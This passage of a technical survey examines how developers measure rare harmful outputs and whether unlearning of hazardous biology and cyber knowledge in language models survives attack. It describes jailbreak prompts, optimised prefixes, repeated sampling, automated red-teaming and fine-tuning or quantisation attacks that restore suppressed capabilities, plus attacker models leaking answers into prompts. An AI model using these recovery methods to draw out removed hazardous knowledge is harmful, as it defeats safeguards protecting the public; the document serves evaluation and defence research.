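The targets included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both long superseded. Across all settings, the forecast for the most dangerous request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. When no test request had passed a chosen danger threshold, Jones and colleagues' forecasts of how often later requests would pass it were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of 2,000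 or more.

This is a large improvement on 3/n for a developer who has only negative results, but the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and both sets of requests came from the same generator. The line also depends on only ten points, so an unlucky test set can shift it considerably.

Later work measures the small probabilities with less computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. When Olmo 3 answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 0.3% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of them. For Llama 3.1, an older model, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

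To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers altered the target model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered model, and corrected for the difference in how likely the two models were to give each answer. For example, an answer that shows the behaviour counts as one hundredth of a success if the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give it. The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. It requires access to the target's weights and a judge model that recognises the behaviour.

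*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. The researchers' tool runs a batch of random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts and repeats. If one prompt in ten gets through each of three rounds, the final event has a probability of one in a thousand. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. The estimates changed substantially with the choice of random prompts, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in real use.

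These methods all need some trace of the behaviour. A model that refuses usually provides one because it occasionally answers anyway, but a model with a suppressed capability may not. If altering its activations doesn't bring the answer back, or if its answers never become partly right, the estimate will be zero or the method won't run. Calculating the probability of the correct answer directly avoids that problem, but every answer has some probability, even in a model that never learned it, so the developer would need a reference model to know what value to expect.

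### From random users to attackers

A bound such as 0.03% limits the average success rate over the probes that a generator writes. It applies to users who write requests in the same proportions, but attackers look for the request that works best. Suppose one probe in 10,000 uses a phrasing that always succeeds, and all other probes fail. The average success rate is then 0.01%, which is within the bound, and a suite of 10,000 independent probes has a 37% chance of missing the phrasing. An attacker who finds it can reuse it and share it with others.

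Angell and colleagues measured how much wording can change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. They had Grok 3 rewrite each of 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, with no attempt to trick the target. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. The highest of 25 estimates will often be somewhat too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

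They also predicted the worst case among held-out wordings with good accuracy. However, they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could be on both sides of the split. The result supports forecasts for more wordings of the same kind, but is little evidence about an attacker who tries something else. Jones and colleagues likewise studied only attackers who don't adapt to the target's answers.

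How well a bound applies to new users depends on how much their requests differ from the generator's. If they are never more than B times as likely as the generator to write any given request, their success rate is at most B times the original bound. Li, Hays and colleagues use the same kind of ratio to correct for tests that don't match real use, and their guarantee requires the ratio to be known and limited. With a B of 10, the developer's bound of 0.03% becomes 0.3%, which may still be acceptable. An attacker who always uses a phrasing that the generator writes once in a million probes has a B of a million, which puts the bound far above 100%, so it rules out no success rate. If the generator never writes that phrasing, no value of B is large enough.

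The developer can instead search for the worst case with an adaptive attacker model, which is closer to what a real attacker would do. But as Eshra and colleagues point out, automated red-teaming deliberately favours prompts that work, so its results no longer correspond to a probability. If such a search finds nothing after 10,000 attempts, the developer can't use 3/n to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

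## How much do prompt-only tests miss?

An unlearned model that fails a direct question may answer it correctly when the question is reworded, preceded by other text, or asked many times. Several groups have measured how often this happens when the model's weights are left unchanged. A correct answer must then come from knowledge that survived unlearning, from the prompt, or from luck, and the studies vary widely in how well they distinguish these sources.

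In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues used attacks on particular unlearning methods to show that features shared by many benchmarks can make unlearning look better than it is. WMDP++, an extension of WMDP, is the fullest recent attempt to build attacks into a benchmark.

### Equal scores, unequal forgetting

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, 2027) applied five unlearning methods to two small, older models. The methods were RMU, negative preference optimisation (NPO), a simpler version of NPO called SimNPO, ELM and OrthoGrad. ELM trains the model to respond to the subject as a novice would, and OrthoGrad adjusts each forgetting step so that it interferes less with material the model should keep.

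The benchmark includes three attacks. The strongest is an automated search for a prefix, a string of text placed before every question. The search doesn't change the weights, but it needs access to them and to the original model. The other two attacks are mostly scripted conversations that lead up to the question, and they don't need this access. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly, where random guessing scores 25%.

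| Model and method | Direct questions | Optimised prefix | Better of two scripted attacks | General exam (MMLU) | Harmless related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untouched | 69 | – | – | 60 | 100 |
| RMU | 25 | 28 | 26 | 40 | 26 |
| ELM | 33 | 49 | 26 | 54 | 48 |
| NPO | 29 | 54 | 25 | 49 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 25 | 37 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27 | 62 | 25 | 54 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B, untouched | 66 | – | – | 59 | 98 |
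| RMU | 32 | 36 | 31 | 58 | 47 |
| ELM | 27 | 49 | 54 | 53 | 28 |
| NPO | 25 | 52 | 27 | 42 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 46 | 41 | 34 | 47 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 31 | 47 | 30 | 53 | 36 |

On Llama-3-8B, RMU and SimNPO look equally successful on direct questions, with scores of 25.0% and 26.1%. The optimised prefix raises the RMU model's score to only 28.1% but the SimNPO model's to 60.1%, restoring about four fifths of the accuracy lost to SimNPO. This is convincing evidence that the SimNPO model kept much of the knowledge, because a single prefix was used for all 1,273 questions. The search fitted that prefix to a sample of the questions, so it can't have contained the answers to the rest.

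RMU's low score is harder to interpret. The same model fell to 26% on harmless questions about neighbouring topics, so it may be damaged in general rather than missing only the targeted knowledge. But damage can't fully explain the score, since SimNPO did almost as badly on those questions (29%) and worse on MMLU, yet the prefix still recovered most of its biology knowledge. The cybersecurity results are clearer. RMU stayed between 26% and 27% under every attack on Llama-3-8B, but it also scored 23% on MMLU. It seems to have lost the ability to answer questions in general, so its low scores aren't evidence of selective forgetting.

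Some of the low scores may not reflect the models' knowledge at all. When Diamant and colleagues put worked examples before the biology questions, the RMU and SimNPO versions of Llama-3-8B each scored exactly 24.67% with more than one kind of example. SimNPO got the same score under both scripted attacks. The most likely reason is that the models gave the same letter every time. If so, these prompts stopped the models from answering properly and could not have shown whether they knew the answers.

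On Llama-3-8B, the scripted attacks never scored above 26% in biology. In cybersecurity, they weakened only one method on that model, OrthoGrad, whose score rose from 28% to 33%. Diamant and colleagues conclude from results like these that models are relatively safe from people without full access. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the scripts barely adapted to the model's replies. One script also doubled ELM's biology score to 54% on another model, Zephyr-7B.

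ELM's weakness on Zephyr-7B is unusually easy to trigger. Placing school and college biology questions and their answers before the test question raised the model's score from 27% to 56%. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a score of 57.3% for an ELM model after adding irrelevant filler text. The filler had no comparable effect on the seven other methods tested. Three very different kinds of text worked about equally well, so the suppression probably depends on something as shallow as how the prompt begins.

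The benchmark's summary score also falls short of a true worst case, because it is the highest result from the three attacks and excludes worked examples and direct questions. For SimNPO on Zephyr-7B, this "maximum" is 41%, below the model's 46% on direct questions.

### An 8B model with a perfect score

The harmless related questions are themselves a model-written test. GPT-5.2 sorted WMDP's questions into 25 categories for each subject and wrote four new ones per category. The researchers told it to write PhD-level questions that matched the depth of the originals without being hazardous. A human expert checked the 100 cybersecurity questions. Checking the biology questions would have taken too much specialist time, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.2 and two other models, which agreed that the questions were correct and needed professional knowledge.

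Before any unlearning, Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, answered all 100 of the new "PhD-level" biology questions correctly. It scored 69% on WMDP's biology questions and 75% on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. In cybersecurity, it scored 97% on the new questions and 44% on WMDP's. Diamant and colleagues don't explain the gap.

The questions may be easy, asking about well-known facts in technical language. They may also be guessable. Writers of multiple-choice questions, human or not, often make the right option longer and more careful than the others, or add wrong options that nobody would choose. One quick check is to show a model the four options without the question. If it still scores well above 25%, the options contain clues to the answer. The answer key, at least, probably contains few errors, given the perfect score.

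Easy questions work well enough for detecting damage to harmless knowledge, which was Diamant and colleagues' purpose, because a fall from 100% to 26% is unmistakable. It is less clear what the model lost. Zephyr-7B with ELM applied scored 28% when asked these questions directly, but 93% when the prompt first gave a few similar questions with answers. Either nearly all of the apparent damage was suppression or, if the questions are guessable, the examples may have restored the model's ability to pick out the best-written option.

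If a developer used questions like these to test whether a capability had been removed, a model could pass the guessable ones without having the capability, and the easy ones would give little evidence about its ability to do expert tasks. Three judge models approved the set without detecting how easy it was, but running it on one ordinary small model was enough to reveal this.

### Prompts that give the answer away

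Most of the errors described so far make a surviving capability look absent. An attacker model can also make an absent capability look present. Diamant and colleagues had planned to use PAIR, an automated red-teaming method, but some of the attacker's prompts stated the right answer before asking the question. The researchers caught these by checking whether the target was only repeating what it had been told. Other prompts contained hints that nudged the target towards the right option. The researchers had no reliable way to exclude these, so they dropped PAIR from the benchmark.

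The same difficulty affects *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which otherwise makes the best case for machine-written probes. An attacker model wrote 1,500 variations of each question. On TOFU, a judge model checked the target's responses for leaks and scored each variation. On WMDP, the score was the probability that the target gave to the right option. The attacker then based the next round on the 20 best variations. After five rounds, the search had tried up to 4,220 prompts per question, stopping at the first success. The attacker and the judge were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can run.

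Direct questions about TOFU's invented authors drew out the forgotten facts less than 5% of the time for each of seven unlearning methods. REBEL succeeded 8.25% to 60% of the time, depending on the method. For RMU, the success rate was 0.25% with direct questions, 1.75% with 1,000 random attempts and 16.5% with REBEL. REBEL's budget was larger than 1,000 attempts, but more random attempts would probably not have closed the gap, because going from 500 to 1,000 added half a percentage point or less for five of the seven methods.

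On 100 of WMDP's biology questions, the rates rose from between 21% and 32% to between 31% and 93%. These figures need a guessing baseline. Ten independent guesses at a four-option question include the right one

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

of the time, and REBEL can make thousands of attempts. On the face of it, then, even 93% could be luck.

Simple luck probably doesn't explain this, because the models didn't guess independently. Ten random attempts included the right letter for only 22% to 50% of the questions, since an unlearned model tends to stick to one answer. But a change of wording can make a model switch letters even if it has no knowledge of the subject, and REBEL searches for wordings that do this. The attacker is given the right answer and the probability of every option. It is instructed to argue against the strongest wrong option and, for these questions, isn't forbidden to give the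 answer away. In two of the three WMDP examples that Rybak and colleagues print, the final prompt contains a materially different question from the original, so it shows very little when the target picks the letter that was right for the original question.

A useful control would be to run the same search for prompts that elicit a chosen wrong answer. If REBEL could make a model choose that answer almost as often as the right one, its success rate would measure how easily wording changes the model's answers, not how much knowledge remains. Rybak and colleagues report neither this control nor a run on a model that was never trained on the material. The methods that REBEL defeated most often were also, with one swap in the order, those whose answers varied most usefully over 1,000 attempts. Surviving knowledge would produce this pattern, but so would a general instability in the model's answers.

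The TOFU results are stronger evidence because the answers are open-ended, the judge is strict, and the attacker's instructions forbid it to include the true answer in its prompts. But some prompts include it anyway. In one printed example, the question is where an author grew up, and the successful prompt names the city. The model had already named the city in reply to the plain question, but the judge missed it. In another example, the model's successful answer is that an author with an Indian name sets most of his novels in South Asia, which it could have guessed from the name. TOFU's reference model was never trained on the information to be removed, so running REBEL on it would show how many successes of this kind to expect when there is nothing to recover.

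### Asking again

Repeating the question is the cheapest way to search. Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next word, so it gives the same answer every time. Deployed models usually sample from their probabilities instead. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what this adds. With S as the score of an answer, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one, their measure is the expected highest score in k attempts:

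leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

They estimated it from 200 answers to each question. If c of the n answers leak, and answers either leak or don't, the estimated chance that k attempts include a leak is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. One leak in 200 is enough to give a 64% chance at 128 attempts.

The results below are for TOFU and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with an automated check of whether an answer implies the true one.

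| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Reference model, never trained on the authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all current methods fail to achieve true forgetting. Their reference model makes this less clear, because it "leaked" 62.2% of facts it had never seen. Many of the answers, such as an author's genre or profession, are guessable, especially in 128 attempts. NPO leaks about 12 percentage points more than the reference model, which does suggest surviving knowledge, but BLUR-NPO leaks less than the reference model does. In the study's second benchmark, based on news articles, the reference model also guessed within 64 attempts that 669 would replace 666 as the number of a Polish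 bus route.

An average over single attempts hides most of the effect of random sampling. NPO's leak rate was 19.0% with greedy decoding and 20.5% with random sampling because two opposite changes nearly cancelled out. Questions that never leaked with greedy decoding leaked 10.7% of the time with sampling, while those that always leaked with greedy decoding did so only 62.4% of the time. An attacker who can ask again benefits from the first change and loses little from the second.

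Reisizadeh and colleagues also repeatedly sampled a model's answers during unlearning and added the worst leaks to the forget set. This reduced the leak rate at 128 attempts to 4.1%. However, the training and the test used the same questions, so the result is little evidence that the model would leak less on other wordings. A company that offers a model through an API can use a simpler defence, which is to restrict sampling to the few most probable words. The leak rate on TOFU then hardly rises with repeated attempts, but someone who has the weights can remove the restriction.

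Repetition did not help against every model. On WMDP's biology questions, the NPO model stayed at 26% no matter how many attempts it had. It wrote gibberish when asked for free-text answers, and when the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, it chose that more than 90% of the time. The RMU model leaked more with repeated random sampling, including in its free-text answers, where guessing a letter can't help.

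More recent work treats sampling as a standard attack. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes it among its recovery methods, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) compares it with three other attacks on four unlearning methods. Jailbreak prompts recovered the most, between 38% and 54%. Sampling at several levels of randomness recovered 34% to 47%, slightly more than extended conversations and clearly more than paraphrases. All four attacks ranked the methods in the same order, so unlike on WMDP++, a simple test would have identified the most resistant method.

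### When the search finds nothing

An adaptive attacker model clearly finds more than a fixed set of questions. REBEL's results on TOFU suggest gains of roughly 8 to 58 percentage points over direct questions, though an unknown part of the gain comes from hints and guesses. The search takes a few thousand short prompts per question, so a developer has little reason not to run it. If it succeeds on the tested model but not on the reference model, that is good evidence that the capability survived.

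A failed search is much weaker evidence. In 2024, Li and colleagues published an RMU version of Zephyr-7B after an automated prompt search failed to get an answer out of it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue that the noise RMU adds to a model's activations also interferes with the standard search, which can then fail even if the knowledge remains. They adapted the search to RMU and found a prefix, fitted to only six questions, that raised the published model's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Jang and colleagues still described removal by RMU as robust in a later paper, after trying rewordings, translations and filler text.

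Diamant and colleagues later ran this adapted attack on the same published model and reached only 36.4%. The knowledge in the model hadn't changed, so the 17-point difference must come from how the two groups ran the search. A developer who had seen only the later result would have greatly overestimated how much knowledge had been removed.

REBEL's weakest results are open to the same doubt. It raised a SimNPO version of Llama-3-8B from 22% to only 33% on WMDP, which might look like successful removal. The optimised prefix recovered 60% from Diamant and colleagues' SimNPO version of the same model. The two groups tested different copies and scored them differently, but the comparison shows how much a search limited to fluent prompts might miss.

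These scores can also exaggerate the danger, because a person who wanted help with a weapon would need more than correct multiple-choice answers. Łucki and colleagues found that a prefix could restore most of a model's multiple-choice score while its written answers remained often wrong and overconfident.

Even testing every possible prompt would leave out other ways to elicit a capability, such as further training. *BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method that held up well on TOFU against paraphrases, jailbreak templates and optimised text, but did less well when an attacker could train the model further on the forgotten data.

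## What do relearning attacks reveal?

A relearning attack briefly trains a model to try to restore a removed capability faster than the model could learn it from scratch. If a few minutes of training restore the answers, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. But the model could also have learned the correct answers from the training itself.

Two controls help to separate recovery from fresh learning. The first is to test the model only on facts that the training data neither contains nor implies. Suppose the developer with the unlearned biology model splits the 1,000 questions into 800 for training and 200 for testing, after checking that the answers to the 800 don't help with the other 200. A model that has lost all 1,000 facts will learn the 800 and keep guessing on the 200. The second control is to give exactly the same training to a reference model, which never saw the material.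 Its score shows how much the training itself teaches, including the answer format and any hints that the developer overlooked. With A for accuracy on the held-out questions, the recovered part is

(A_after − A_before) for the unlearned model − (A_after − A_before) for the reference model

If the unlearned model goes from 25% to 60% and the reference model from 25% to 31%, new learning accounts for 6 points of the unlearned model's 35-point gain. The other 29 come from knowledge that unlearning left behind.

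### Holding back some of the facts

In a 2024 study, Deeb and Roger unlearned sets of independent facts from Llama 3 8B, then trained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions about four fifths of the facts and tested it on 157 questions about the held-out fifth. Three of the sets covered facts the model had learned in ordinary training: the years of major 20th-century events, MMLU questions grouped so that the groups had little in common, and a version of WMDP without its overlapping questions. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

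Their measure, the recovery rate, is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, including RMU. The rate includes lucky guesses, so if the original model scored 70%, a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing and have a recovery rate of 36%. A model with a recovery rate of 88% would score about 62%, which is roughly four fifths of the way from 25% to 70%. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived, even after allowing for guessing.

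Deeb and Roger also reported the best result from six learning rates and six passes through the data, which makes every score slightly too high. On a fourth set of facts, random birth years for invented people, a model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% after the same training, so neither fresh learning nor the choice of the best run added much.

When the researchers first taught the model the birth years by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, retraining brought back much less, with recovery rates below 35% for two of the three methods. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its changes are easier to undo. The popular benchmark TOFU also teaches a model invented facts before removing them, so its results may make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from ordinary training.

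### Harmless text can be enough

An attacker may not have any of the forgotten material. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried loosely related public text instead. For 15 WMDP questions, they found public articles and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background that didn't contain the answers. They trained unlearned models on this text and then asked 70 questions without answer options. In one example, GPT-4 scored the model's answer 8 before unlearning, 1 afterwards and 8 again after training on two articles. The score measures how relevant an answer is to the question, so it doesn't show that the restored answer was correct.

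Their tests with names are more convincing. They had a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then trained it on passages without the sentences that mentioned Hermione Granger, and the model produced her name again. In this test and a similar one on TOFU, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often as the unlearning got heavier.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of the sentences used for retraining can matter more than their topic. The paper first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark on which text closer in topic to the forgotten material had appeared to restore more of it. BLUR used one training pass through each text, so longer texts produced more updates to the weights. When the researchers gave every text the same number of steps and took the best result along the way, most of the advantage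 of related text disappeared. When the forgotten material was Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as text about the characters.

They then had a model forget the full names of some TOFU authors and compared two sets of training questions. One set asked about other details of the same authors, while the other asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model had not been told to forget. The second set's questions resembled the original ones, and training on them restored the forgotten names far better for all three unlearning methods, even though the first set contained those names.

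The unlearned models had mainly suppressed the stock phrase that introduces the answer, such as "the author's full name is", and the names to a lesser extent. Training on other authors restored the phrase, and the models then produced the names as well.

The evidence that sentence form matters is weaker outside TOFU, whose questions are unusually rigid in form. In WMDP, the texts closest in topic are also the closest in form, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Even so, a developer who chooses relearning data only by topic could easily miss a capability that the model still has.

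### Training on retained data alone

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran the cleanest version of the experiment, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, chosen because a model recognises typical ones even if it hasn't trained on them. After unlearning, accuracy on the forget set was around 50%, close to that of a model retrained without those pictures. The researchers then trained the unlearned models and the retrained model further on the retained pictures alone. Accuracy on the forget set stayed at about 50% for the retrained model but rose to nearly 100% for several of the unlearned models.

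The attack used no forgotten pictures, and the same extra training did not improve the reference model, so the recovered accuracy must have come from information still in the attacked model's weights. The main limitation is that recognising particular pictures is very different from knowing biology.

Siddiqui and colleagues also looked for properties of the weights that predict which models resist. One is the distance between the unlearned and the original weights, ‖θ_unlearned − θ_original‖₂. The other comes from blending the two models,

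θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_unlearned

and measuring accuracy as α goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two models are linearly connected, which suggests that unlearning hasn't changed the model fundamentally. If it collapses in between, there is a barrier. The retrained model had a barrier between it and the original, while the easily reversed methods tended to have none and to have moved the weights very little.

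The distance a method moved the weights predicted resistance to relearning better than the size of the barrier did. A method designed to create a barrier produced a large one but resisted relearning less well than methods that moved the weights further. Of the two most resistant methods, one added random noise to every weight before further training on retained data, and the other rewarded distance directly. Both also had some of the lowest accuracies on ordinary test pictures.

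How far unlearning moves a model's weights can't show that knowledge was removed, because noise also moves the weights without targeting any particular knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same objection in its title and compares three relearning attacks on language models. One trains the model on data it was meant to retain, one on data it was meant to forget, and one on a mixture of both. The mixture recovered the most for every unlearning method. Some models looked robust when the attacker had only retained data, but returned most of the forgotten content once the attacker had forgotten data too. Part of that extra recovery may be the model learning the content again from the attacker's data.

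### Tampering as a forecast of unseen prompts

Relearning is one kind of tampering attack. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether such attacks can also be used to predict a model's vulnerability to prompts that nobody has tried yet. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight snapshots of each run, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models.

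Five of the attacks changed only the input: two searches guided by the model's gradients, a search that favoured natural-sounding text, a search run by an attacker model, and a handwritten prompt. Six changed the model. One shifted its input embeddings, one shifted its hidden activations, one deleted 15% of its weights, and one fine-tuned it on unrelated encyclopedia text. The last two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one by updating all the weights and the other by training only a small add-on (LoRA). Each attack had to work for all questions at once, so it couldn't just force the right letter on one of them.

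The table gives WMDP biology scores for the best snapshot of each method, along with a score for the quality of ordinary conversation.

| Unlearning method | Direct questions | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with simulated attacks on activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
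| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR, trained against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Tampering brought back 40 points after representation rerouting, while prompt attacks gained only two. The method looks excellent on the first two scores, so a developer who stopped there would probably have declared the knowledge gone.

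Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, but their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps, so the 16-step limit may not hold for every attack. In the shortest and most revealing attack, a single training step on 64 excerpts of harmless biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The excerpts came to at most about 33,000 tokens, which is very little text for learning hundreds of new answers in one step.

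When used to forecast the results of prompt attacks, fine-tuning rarely understated what they could do. The better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute also ran a prompt attack that they kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. In a separate test, Che and colleagues used the results of four other attacks to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would do. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, which increased the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%.

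These results are weaker evidence than 65 independent models would provide, because all 65 come from one base model and 64 are snapshots of just eight training runs. The forecast also transferred poorly to other tasks. Success at tampering on WMDP was only weakly related to results on the Institute's own biology evaluation. The researchers repeated the work on nine published models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation.

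Fine-tuning restored most of the score for nearly every method, so it would have outperformed almost any prompt attack, and its success is weak evidence of which models are vulnerable to prompts. To take reassurance from a failed fine-tuning attack, a developer needs evidence that prompts also fail whenever fine-tuning does. Only one of the eight methods, TAR, resisted fine-tuning, and the TAR model could barely hold a conversation.

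It is also unclear which kind of tampering best predicts the results of prompt attacks. In Che and colleagues' data, pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text tracked those results fairly well, while fine-tuning on biology tracked them less consistently. But when Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods, also on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, resistance to jailbreak prompts correlated more with resistance to training on the forget set than with resistance to unrelated training.

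### Unlearning designed to survive retraining

Several newer methods try to make relearning harder. One approach starts from the observation that ordinary unlearning leaves a model in a precarious position, where a small change to the weights is enough to reverse it. Sharpness-aware unlearning therefore minimises the forget penalty for the worst small change δ,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ), plus λ ℓ_r(θ)

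where ℓ_f and ℓ_r are the penalties for the forget and retain sets, λ is the weight on retention, and ρ limits the size of the change. Fan and colleagues tested this and three other robust designs with 100 steps of training on the forget set and, separately, 250 steps on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. All but one consistently improved resistance to both.

Some of that resistance may come from damage to the model's general abilities, since a model that can't write a sentence will fail a relearning test regardless of what it knows about biology. Among methods with no special protection, those that lower the probability of the forgotten text, such as NPO, generally resisted training on the forget set better than RMU did. But the NPO model also wrote gibberish in answer to a WMDP question, and TAR's protection came with much worse written answers.

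Yoon, Hong and colleagues turned their finding about sentence form into a defence. Before unlearning, they had GPT-4o rewrite the forget questions in many different forms. After 50 steps of unlearning, training on name questions about other authors no longer brought the forgotten names back. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, scoring 0.41 instead of 0.10 for text overlap on retained questions. They tested the defence mainly against the kind of training text that had led to it, but a real attacker could choose another kind.

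*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) looks for resistance to relearning in the minor components of a model's internal representations, and tests for it with Deeb and Roger's held-out split. This is a better test than *BLADE*'s, which trains on the whole forget set, because training on the forgotten facts can teach them again.

### Does the training teach or reveal?

Some attacks recover knowledge without giving the model the answers, so they avoid the standard objection to relearning attacks, which is that fine-tuning may have taught the answers. Siddiqui and colleagues used no forgotten pictures in their attack. Fan and colleagues found that compressing a model, which involves no training data, can also bring knowledge back. On a benchmark based on books, rounding the weights to four bits in a model unlearned with NPO raised its score on the forgotten material from 2.1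 to 30.3, while its score on retained material fell from 55 to 49. The same compression recovered nothing on WMDP.

The objection is serious in other experiments, because a model can learn a new skill surprisingly quickly. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models without ever rewarding them for predicting a reply to check. When they added this practice late in training, the models learned the skill with less than 8% of the data a new model needed, even counting the warm-up. Fast learning is therefore weak evidence of surviving knowledge unless a reference model learns more slowly.

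Marosi and Antal made that comparison too. They took models that had learned to handle check and removed the skill by unlearning or by withdrawing the practice. Models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data as these models to reach the same level from the same starting score. Even without renewed practice, models unlearned by gradient ascent recovered within 12 steps, putting 81–91% of the relevant probability on legal replies. Models that had never been taught the skill moved by less than 3 percentage points.

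This experiment addresses a limitation of Deeb and Roger's design, which works for separate facts but not for skills such as programming, where almost any practice helps with the test. The chess models were tiny, though, with at most 163 million parameters. In larger models trained on web text, having once had a grammatical skill gave little or no advantage in relearning it.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested the relearning method on versions of two small language models. Some versions had learned the birth cities of invented people and then unlearned them with their lower layers frozen, which guaranteed that those layers still encoded the facts. Other versions had never learned the facts. Kaleem measured how often a forgotten fact from the first group scored higher than a never-learned fact from the second, with 50% meaning no difference. Ordinary and reworded questions gave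 51–58%, so they barely distinguished suppressed facts from absent ones. Relearning on half of the people and testing on the other half gave 65–80%.

Kaleem then tried NPO and RMU. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the city from the model's activations, did little better than on a never-taught model. Relearning still showed a difference (58–69% for NPO and 82% for RMU). With only 48 facts per model, 58% could be chance, and Kaleem ran relearning on only one never-taught model. The RMU result is much firmer. A developer relying on probes alone would have concluded that the cities had been removed.

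A check that takes less compute also flagged every unlearned model, because each gave the correct city a far lower probability than the never-taught model did, even after allowing for general damage. This is good evidence of suppression, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover the answer.

These checks need a reference model that was never taught the material, which is usually too expensive to build at full scale. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) points out that nobody can directly observe what a model knows, and it uses facts about TOFU's invented authors, which no ordinary model could have learned. A developer could add invented facts to the held-out questions as a partial substitute for a reference model. If training also raises accuracy on those facts, it is teaching the format or giving away answers. This won't catch answers that the model can work out from real biology in the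 training text.

### When users can't change the weights

Another objection is that most people reach a model through an API and can't retrain it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) bases its main distinction on this difference in access, treating knowledge as concealed if some prompt can recover it and as erased if recovery requires changing the weights. It therefore classifies RMU and NPO as erasure. For someone who has the weights, much of this "erased" knowledge is only suppressed. Even for an API user, whether knowledge counts as erased depends on how well the evaluators searched for prompts that recover it, since Łucki and colleagues found a prefix that restored much of an RMU model's score without changing its weights.

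The objection is strongest for a company that doesn't sell fine-tuning and keeps its weights secure, though weights can leak. A company that sells fine-tuning can reject training data about hazardous biology, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out that harmless data in the right format is much harder to screen.

For a closed model, a successful relearning attack is a warning that an undiscovered prompt might recover the capability, but it doesn't show that such a prompt exists. A company that rejected every removal method vulnerable to relearning would have to reject nearly every method Che and colleagues tested.

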